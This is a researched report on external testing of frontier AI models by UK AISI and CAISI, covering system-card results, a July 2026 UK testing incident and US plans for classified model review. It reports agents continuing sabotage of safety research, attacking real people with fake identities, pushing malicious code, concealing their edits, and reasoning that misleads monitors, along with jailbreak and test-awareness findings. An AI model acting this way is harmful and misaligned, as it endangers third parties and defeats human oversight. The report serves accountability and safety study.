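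The Opus 5 card shows a similar difference. UK AISI found that Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on its cyber evaluations, completing The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts. In its own summary, Anthropic rates Opus 5 below Mythos 5 in cyber abilities. In one of Anthropic's tests, which requires turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Opus 5 succeeded 52.4% of the time, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5.

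Both assessments can be right because they test different skills. UK AISI's ranges test how well a model finds a route through a badly protected network, while Anthropic's test measures how well it writes difficult attack code. The gap between the models therefore looks different depending on which set of results someone reads.

The Opus 5 card also shows that UK AISI's contribution can shrink from one model to the next. It includes the institute's work on cyber ability and sabotage, but the only outside testers it lists for the cyber safeguards are three companies.

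### Sabotage results that changed between cards

The most worrying UK AISI result in the Fable 5 card concerns sabotage of AI safety research. When UK AISI had Mythos 5 take over a task in which sabotage was already under way, the model actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 never sabotaged research of its own accord.

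This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. For Opus 5, UK AISI later reported two cases in 1,482 samples, or 0.1%. If UK AISI used about as many samples for the other models, Mythos 5 would have continued the sabotage in roughly 200 cases and Mythos Preview in about 25.

Comparing results across publications is harder. UK AISI published a rate of 7% for Mythos Preview in April and 2% in June. By June it had repeated the tests on the released versions of the older models and had new methods for making the scenarios realistic. Either change could explain the fall.

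The July card raises another puzzle. UK AISI measures how often a model partly refuses to help with safety research.

| Model | Partial refusals, June card | Partial refusals, July card |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Mythos Preview | 14.6% | 7.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 15.5% | 9.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | 18.1% | 18.1% |

In June, Mythos 5 appeared to refuse about half as often as Mythos Preview. By July there was almost no difference between them, because the figure for Mythos Preview had fallen. UK AISI said another measure had changed because it had written better prompts, but it did not explain this change, which could be a correction, a new way of counting or a difference between test runs.

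For the tests of behaviour, UK AISI had the models' full written reasoning. Anthropic also provided the probabilities that a model assigns to certain words in its output, which the public cannot get, and UK AISI used them to make its scenarios more realistic. But Mythos 5 was better than the earlier models at telling real usage records from artificial copies when asked, and UK AISI would not treat good behaviour in the tests as representative of ordinary use.

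One comparison in the Fable 5 card is easier to check because it used Petri, an open-source tool with a public set of test scenarios. UK AISI and Meridian Labs, a non-profit, ran it on models from several developers. Mythos 5 scored about the same as other recent Claude models and better than competing models. Outsiders can run Petri too, but they would need access to Mythos 5 to repeat the result exactly.

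### Why CAISI is missing

Transformer observed in July 2026 that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both list multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 largely supports this, since several of its headings name UK AISI and none names CAISI. But "vulnerabilities" is a loose description, because most of the UK AISI material is about what the model can do and how it behaves. The only safeguard failures it reports are jailbreaks of Fable 5's cyber protections.

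Transformer used the observation to support the broader claim that UK AISI routinely finds vulnerabilities that other government agencies overlook. The cards can't show this, because readers can't tell from them whether CAISI missed a vulnerability or found it and reported it privately.

CAISI may have done less testing than UK AISI. It has far less money, and two of UK AISI's main subjects in the Fable 5 card, sabotage and ease of monitoring, are less central to CAISI, which emphasizes cyber, biological and chemical threats. CAISI's results may also have come too late for the original card. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline because of American export controls, and that testing may have taken place after the launch.

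Secrecy is another possible explanation. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and a developer could not publish classified findings. In June 2026, the same month as the Fable 5 card, the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. It is unclear whether this affected what developers could say about CAISI's work.

CAISI may also give its findings to developers on the understanding that they stay private, or developers may choose not to mention them. OpenAI credited CAISI by name in a 2025 post, so there was no general ban on doing so at that time. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists CAISI, UK AISI and METR among those that have tested its models. CAISI has therefore tested at least some Anthropic models, though this card does not mention CAISI.

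The Fable 5 card also mentions a partner that it does not name. Anthropic introduces this partner's work in almost the same words as UK AISI's, as open-ended testing of the final launch version of the cyber safeguards. The partner could be CAISI, another government's testers or a private company.

A small budget and private reporting are probably both part of the explanation. A complete lack of testing is the least likely, because Transformer's sources described CAISI's continuing work.

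Silence about UK AISI is easier to interpret because the two earlier cards included its findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has no heading for UK AISI, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* confirms that the institute did not test Mythos 5.1 before release. The card's summary names METR as an outside tester. Anthropic's cards have not included CAISI findings as consistently, so CAISI's absence from any one card is much weaker evidence about whether it tested the model.

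### An outside analysis of Anthropic's card

Few outsiders have examined whether readers can verify these documents. One that has is the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a longer report that compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers assessed how open the documents were and whether an outsider could check the results, but they did not test the models.

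They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest scores. Some depended on Anthropic's internal software or private methods, and others needed very large computing budgets or versions of the model unavailable to the public. OpenAI and Google had similar practices. Anthropic gave more information than either company about how its model compared with competitors and about contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. But it had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

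Outsiders also cannot repeat most of the UK AISI results in the card, because doing so would require private tasks, unreleased checkpoints and special access from Anthropic. UK AISI's involvement gives readers a valuable second judgement, but they still have to trust UK AISI.

Simula also criticised Anthropic for reporting declines in safety under a reassuring headline. The sabotage result supports this criticism. In the executive summary, Anthropic describes Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly behind Mythos Preview's, but doesn't mention that Mythos 5 continued sabotage far more often than either. The summary does disclose some worse results on conversations about suicide and self-harm.

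The evidence is less clear for Simula's claim that Mythos 5 had become worse at resisting prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on safety tests for coding and computer use, and got the best result yet on one external prompt-injection benchmark.

The researchers also objected to a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. This was apparently an early version of Anthropic's restriction on using Fable 5 to develop rival AI models. According to the card's changelog, Anthropic had changed the restriction by 11 June, two days after release, so that affected requests go to an Opus model. Users of Anthropic's own apps now get a notice when this happens.

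Simula's summary reports that UK AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. That ratio matches the 14% and 2% in the card, but the summary omits that those figures apply only when sabotage was already under way. In tests that did not start that way, UK AISI found no sabotage by Mythos 5.

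## The UK testing incident of July 2026

Less than two months after the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card came out, Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test run by UK AISI. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents assigned to break into a simulated network took 19 unsanctioned actions against people and organisations on the live internet. UK AISI disclosed this on 4 August, a week after discovering it. The disclosure details working practices that the institute's ordinary publications leave out.

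UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. This was not pre-deployment testing of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already released to selected organisations in June. The incident therefore shows a good deal about how the institute runs its tests, but nothing about how early it gets new models.

### What the agents did

UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on the two ranges. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35 and the other five models for the remaining 44. Agents took 19 actions that went beyond their task, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine runs (21% of its total), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run (3% of its total).

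These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would do this again, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. This also matters for UK AISI's other results, because a score such as "six of ten attempts" assumes that each attempt starts afresh, which may not hold when agents have open internet access. There is no sign that this affected a published score.

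The worst episode lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities*. Mythos 5 inferred from thin evidence that the simulated network used software from a real open-source project, and tried to get malicious code into that project. It used several fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes to the project, into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

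Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. UK AISI says they did so because they kept looking for a way to finish a hard task, which faults in the test sometimes made harder. Some prompts prohibited access to the part of the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that ten Mythos 5 runs had these flawed instructions, which would be nearly a quarter of the 43. In seven of those ten, the model tried to attack the forbidden route. The faulty prompts can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

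The public accounts differ on what the prompts prohibited. UK AISI wrote that it had not specifically told the agents to stay off the internet or to avoid manipulating people. But OpenAI said that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions used the internet in ways the prompt forbade, Shepparton News reported. Both statements could be true if the prompt banned only certain uses of the internet, or if the two ranges had different prompts.

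### What the incident revealed about the institute's methods

| Practice | In July 2026 | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open as standard in cyber tests | Staff must justify it each time |
| Developers' cyber filters | Off | None |
| Monitoring | General security monitoring only | Live monitoring that can flag or block actions |
| Detection | More than two days after the first unsanctioned actions | Expected to improve with live monitoring |
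| Containment | Within about an hour of the alert | Limits on what an agent can do, set in advance |
| Task design | Some tasks ruled out their intended solution | Checks that each task is solvable as intended |

Most surprisingly, the agents that UK AISI was testing for hacking ability had the freest access to the internet, while all its other evaluations already used fine-grained network controls. The institute allowed this because real attackers are online and the agents needed to download tools. It admitted that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praised the 35-page technical report as admirably thorough, but asked why such a test was running without better monitoring four days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident.

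UK AISI noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The unsanctioned activity had gone on for more than two days before the alert, and it might have gone unnoticed for longer if the agent had avoided Tor. Narayan told The Indian Express that the institute "caught it and stopped it quickly", which is fair only for what happened after the alert. Containment may not have ended the worst run, which XenoSpectrum says continued until the agent reached its token limit.

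None of the agents broke out of the sandbox, the isolated environment that separates a test from the institute's other systems, and UK AISI says none tried to. According to XenoSpectrum's summary of Anthropic's later review, Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the password of the evaluation computer in six runs. The two accounts are compatible if that computer was the agent's own machine inside the sandbox.

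UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, announced that the institute had made the changes to internet access, monitoring and test design, and could resume most of its testing. The National Cyber Security Centre, another government body, supported the work. No outside organisation has publicly confirmed that the new controls are effective. The controls may also affect the results, since an agent that can't fetch its own tools could score lower than one that can, so cyber scores from before and after the incident may not be comparable.

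In August UK AISI said it was also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. Such searches can miss incidents too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts from the company's cyber tests found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real systems. A fourth was found later, in transcripts the scan had missed.

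Other developers disclosed similar cases in 2026. OpenAI reported that its models had exploited shared infrastructure during cyber tests, reached the internet and accessed other organisations' systems. Meta and Google also reported incidents. UK AISI's case is unusual because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. In Anthropic's four cases, the models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment let them connect.

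### The two reviews of October 2026

On 23 October Anthropic and UK AISI each published a review of Mythos 5's behaviour. These were separate analyses, though Kumari called them a joint review in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The two teams shared and discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two fully independent studies would be.

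Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) is the source of the reported figure of 9 out of 43. The 43 are the Mythos 5 runs among UK AISI's original 122. Of the ten problem runs, nine were by Mythos 5 and one was by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic judged the worst case about as serious as one of its own incidents, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

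Both reviews considered whether Mythos 5 thought its targets were real. In August, UK AISI had called the evidence mixed. The agent often referred to the maintainer as a "persona", as if the person were part of the exercise. But Obsolete reports that it concluded, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", and then continued the attack.

To investigate this, a UK AISI team replayed the incident in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Summaries replace the older parts of a long run, and the team took the one from just before the model submitted its malicious code. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator generated the outside world's responses. In separate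 trials, they stopped the run and asked the model about the situation.

After about four insertions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet with all 16 insertions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing, so not every run involved a completed harmful act. The replays also began with the attack well under way, so they are better evidence that Mythos 5 rarely stops an attack than of how often it would start one.

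Järviniemi and colleagues call the likely cause "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the maintainer, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model in the comparison. In some answers it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were fake. The researchers suspect that training rewarded task completion too strongly, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to test this.

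The pattern would also make models harder to supervise. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept a false explanation that sounds innocent. Anthropic found that, for this reason, one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident.

### Better training or better recognition of tests

UK AISI then tested whether the behaviour was specific to one model and one case. It ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, two to five times each, and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

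| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
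| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5. Mythos 5 also did worse than other models in Anthropic's own replays of the incident. Kumari reports that it launched the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developer intends, may have contributed to the newer models' better results. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they can't confidently credit better alignment, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their behaviour. UK AISI says only that recognising the test might have caused the improvement. XenoSpectrum describes this as a disagreement about the cause, but both explanations are tentative, and the two organisations differ more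 in how much credit they give to the newer models' good results.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a general problem for tests of behaviour. A model passes such a test by doing nothing wrong, so one that would never attack gets the same result as one that attacks only when it concludes that it is not being monitored. Tests of ability are partly protected, because a model that completes an attack has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. Awareness can still lower the score if the model holds back.

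Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. A model may attack because it believes that its surroundings are simulated and nobody will get hurt, but it might hold back in real use. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. The researchers still counted its attacks as violations, because the attacks went beyond the task even in a simulation. They also recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when a model claims to be in a simulation, since Mythos 5 made that claim about a real person.

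Awareness is also hard to measure. In only 2% of its runs did Mythos 5 raise the possibility that it was in an alignment test. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it identified alignment as at least part of the purpose 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the idea, or the model may have had suspicions that it didn't write down, so its written reasoning may be an incomplete record of what it recognised.

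Test awareness alone could explain the low attack rates only if it were almost universal. If Mythos 5.1 attacked as often as Mythos 5 (in 60% of runs) when it did not suspect a test, and never when it did, it would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs to reach the observed 0.3%. Under the same assumptions, Opus 5 would have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs to reach its observed 1%. Awareness that widespread is possible, especially if some of it is unspoken, but a mixture of better training and better recognition of tests seems more likely than recognition alone.

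Other evidence suggests that the improvement is real but smaller than UK AISI's table implies. eWeek reported an Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. That 30% is about a hundred times the 0.3% that UK AISI measured for the same model. The two tests used different scenarios and definitions, so the results don't contradict each other, but the 0.3% figure can't be treated as a general property of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had released the model without first giving UK AISI access.

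The models' stated reasons help a little. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly gave the reasons a well-trained model should give for holding back, that an attack would be out of scope or harmful. But a model that suspected a test might write the same thing. The reasons are more useful as a warning about GPT-5.5. It never delivered an attack, but it mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier.

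UK AISI used Opus 5, one of the models under test, to simulate the outside world and classify the models' behaviour. If Opus 5 classified its own family of models leniently, that could affect the comparison. Such leniency is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 60% against 1%, and Mythos 5 belongs to the same family.

### Who can examine the transcripts

To judge between the two explanations, an outsider would want to read the runs in which newer models held back and check the order of events. Training looks like the better explanation if a model first dismissed an attack as harmful and only later wondered whether it was being tested. If the model became careful only after suspecting a test, awareness looks like the better explanation. The published percentages don't show this order, and the researchers chose the published excerpts for clarity.

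Only a few people at Anthropic and UK AISI could analyse the unredacted transcripts of the incident, while a larger group could see redacted versions. There are good reasons for this, since the records involve real people and detailed attack methods. But it means the two organisations with the most at stake, the model's developer and the body that ran the test, control most of the evidence.

Transcripts alone might not settle the matter, because a model can recognise a test without saying so in them. Stronger evidence would come from giving the same model versions of a task that differ only in how much they look like a test, and checking whether it attacks more often when the task looks less like one. That would require access to the models with their cyber filters off. Records of how the newer models behave in ordinary use would also help, but the developers hold them.

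METR is the outside body most likely to find out more. In August UK AISI said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review but was still settling the scope. By October it was giving METR the transcripts and "relevant access". It has not said publicly how long METR will have, or whether METR can publish findings that the institute dislikes. Anthropic has been more specific about its agreement with METR for a separate investigation into the four incidents in Anthropic's own tests. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks. It lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question staff, who may share confidential information. No METR findings on the UK incident are known as of early December 2026.

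## US public reports, the order to stop them, and the classified framework

On 4 August 2026, the Trump administration told a few technology companies that it would not publish its new rules for reviewing advanced AI models, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). UK AISI disclosed its testing incident the same day. CAISI had been fairly open over the previous year, but almost entirely about Chinese models.

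### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI's known evaluation reports from 2025 and 2026 cover only models that the public could already use, so CAISI needed no agreement with their developers. The administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models, as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* explains.

| Published | Model | Tests of ability | Main finding |
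|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 13 benchmarks | Best American model ahead on almost all of them |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 8 benchmarks | Best Chinese model yet, but behind older American ones in hacking and software |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 benchmarks | About eight months behind American models |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 9 benchmarks | Level with an American model released six months earlier |
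| 23 July 2026, with UK AISI | Kimi K3 | Exploit writing and The Last Ones | Ahead of GLM-5.2, far behind the best American models |

The September 2025 report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The widest gaps in ability were in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also found that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that attackers had planted in their work.

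Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report proved that "American AI dominates". His department, which oversees CAISI, promotes American technology and so had an interest in this result. Readers can at least check the report's wording against its tables. In its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot AI model, CAISI called the model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The two models tied at 40% on Cybench, but on CVE-Bench, the other hacking test, Kimi scored 50.5% and DeepSeek 36.7%, the largest gain on any of the eight benchmarks.

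To combine many benchmarks into one score, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from exam scoring. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In CAISI's (2026) report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, the method predicts that GPT-5.5 will succeed about 93% of the time.

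DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of benchmarks. It says it chose its own before seeing the results, which is a good safeguard against picking tests because V4 did badly on them. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows the gap between the US and China roughly steady, while CAISI's chart shows it widening.

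Outsiders can't easily settle this, because the gap is smallest on the tests they can most easily repeat. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one public set of mathematics problems. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private software test that CAISI built, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek's score on the hacking benchmark was partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks. Private tasks guard against leaked answers, but the eight-month figure depends heavily on results that readers have to take on trust, and on CAISI's decision to give five subjects equal weight.

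### What these reports reveal about American models

The 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026), which covers a Chinese company's model, is the most informative about CAISI's methods. It also includes new scores for American models, among them Mythos Preview. The table gives scores on the two hacking benchmarks, with standard errors.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
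| Mythos Preview | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 65.6% ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 70.5% ± 2.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% ± 1.1 | 48.4% ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% ± 0.9 | 39.3% ± 2.9 |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets in turning each into a working attack. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult hacking puzzles. Mythos is clearly better at the browser attacks, but GPT-5.5's lead on the puzzles is only about 1.3 times the combined standard error, so it could be due to chance. UK AISI had also found the two models nearly equal on short challenges, which gives some independent support to both bodies' results.

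According to the report, CAISI tested the abilities of the three American models using versions without "system-level safeguards", the filters that surround a model. These versions could still refuse requests because CAISI did not remove the protections that come from training. CAISI accessed the models through cloud services and did not run them on its own machines.

The comparison of safeguards was less even. The American models ran with the filters ordinary customers get, while the Chinese models ran without added filters, as they would for someone who had downloaded them. This is a fair comparison of the products as people use them, but it doesn't show whose training makes a model refuse more reliably. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking questions but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit without an openly malicious purpose.

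CAISI discloses its token budgets, but they are hard to compare with UK AISI's. On CTF-Archive, each model had one million "weighted" tokens. A token the model writes counts in full, a new token it reads counts 23%, and every token read, including repeats, adds another 2%. A model could reread 25 million tokens and use only half its budget, so the cap is looser than it looks beside UK AISI's budgets of 2.5 million or 100 million tokens.

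The scores also depend on details that CAISI doesn't fully explain. Six days after this report, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI gave GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench as 24%. That is higher than the earlier score by more than twice the earlier score's standard error, and neither report explains the difference. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

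CAISI doesn't disclose when it tested the American models, whether it had access to them before release, or what it told their developers. Its reports are good evidence that it can run and document a large set of tests, but they can't show whether it works as carefully in the limited time before an American model is released.

### The reported order to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported on 9 June 2026 that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put a new executive order into effect. The sources identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials behind the instruction. CAISI was to continue testing and share its results within the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's story.

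The reported motive was concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That concern is a stronger reason to withhold attack methods than to withhold summary scores. Rivalry may also have contributed, since the Journal's sources said some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The instruction is not public. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The account of the pause is therefore plausible but second-hand, and the pause's exact scope is unknown.

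In response to the report, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He supported a role for the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence and protects government networks, but wanted it to work alongside CAISI. Neither official appears to have replied publicly.

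CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after his letter and its assessment of Kimi K3 six days after that. So the pause was short, had exceptions, or never covered Chinese models. The last explanation fits the AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to publish on those models. According to CAISI's summary (2026), staff completed the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July, nine days before CAISI published it. The published version cites Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so someone was still editing it on the day it came out. The delay could be due to a new layer of official review or to ordinary editing.

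The last known CAISI report devoted to an American model is the one on o1 from December 2024. The pause can't explain the first 18 months of the gap since then. It may mainly have prevented future reports of this kind, rather than ended a regular practice of publishing them. Some results on American models still reach the public, as comparison scores in the July reports. The Kimi K3 assessment is the most recent CAISI evaluation known as of early December 2026.

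### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, a week before the Journal's story. The White House published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, which covers advanced models, gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to set up a review process. They had to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

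The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmarking process to assess models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. It is slightly unclear whether this means setting the threshold or deciding that a particular model has passed it. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency, not a civilian body like NIST.

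Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days for the government's review.

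Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which could be weeks before public release. Many news reports instead describe the period as ending at public release. Thirty days is a maximum, with no minimum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still be within the terms.

Section 3 does not require the agencies to test a model they receive, write a report or publish one. They are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The government's access comes with nondisclosure requirements, which protect the developer's trade secrets but may also keep findings private. Under another section, the order creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a member of the public could not use it to demand results in court.

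A developer can avoid an NSA review before release by not offering its model, because the order gives the agency no power to demand an unreleased one. Once a model is released, the NSA can test it as any other user could. Breaking Defense (2026) argued that developers can't opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the order directs the agency to build its benchmark whether or not they cooperate, but this is true only of released models.

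The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that major developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to reveal the risks. It added that collecting sensitive details about models in government systems creates a target for attackers. The order provides no new money. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubted whether CISA could do its share, since the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. These cuts may leave more of the work and judgement to the NSA, which has far more technical expertise.

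### The framework that the White House did not publish

The 1 August deadline passed without an announcement. Two days later an unnamed White House official said the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials briefed a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described the document under discussion as the current draft and wrote that it was unclear whether it was final.

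Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from people who attended the briefing or heard about it. The fullest account is Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

| Question | Reported answer | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national-security risk | What "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk" mean |
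| Which version? | As close to launch-ready as possible | Whether developers also supply a reduced-safeguard model |
| How long? | Up to 30 days | Any minimum |
| Who reviews it? | Officials from several agencies | CAISI's role |
| How do they protect it? | High-security environments and detailed access logs | Whose employees face limits on using the model |
| Who gets early access next? | None | Criteria for trusted partners |

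A nearly finished model will closely match the version that customers get, so testing it avoids the problem of reviewing an outdated checkpoint. But a serious flaw found at that stage is harder to fix without delaying the launch, and the company may resist a delay.

The reported limits on employees could matter a great deal, depending on whose employees they cover. Nolan reads the phrase as restricting the developer's own staff while the government has the model. If so, the framework would apply to models that companies use internally before release, which most oversight proposals overlook. However, the order requires protection against "insider risk" when the government has access, so the limits may apply only to government employees.

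Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, and the British government did not respond to requests for comment. If UK AISI doesn't qualify, a developer that follows the framework might have to withhold a covered model from it until the American review ends, or even until public release.

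The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), which carries an AFP report, suggests the aim was to help American companies compete with China. There is also a practical argument for excluding Chinese models, since their developers are unlikely to give them to the NSA before release and CAISI can test them once they are public.

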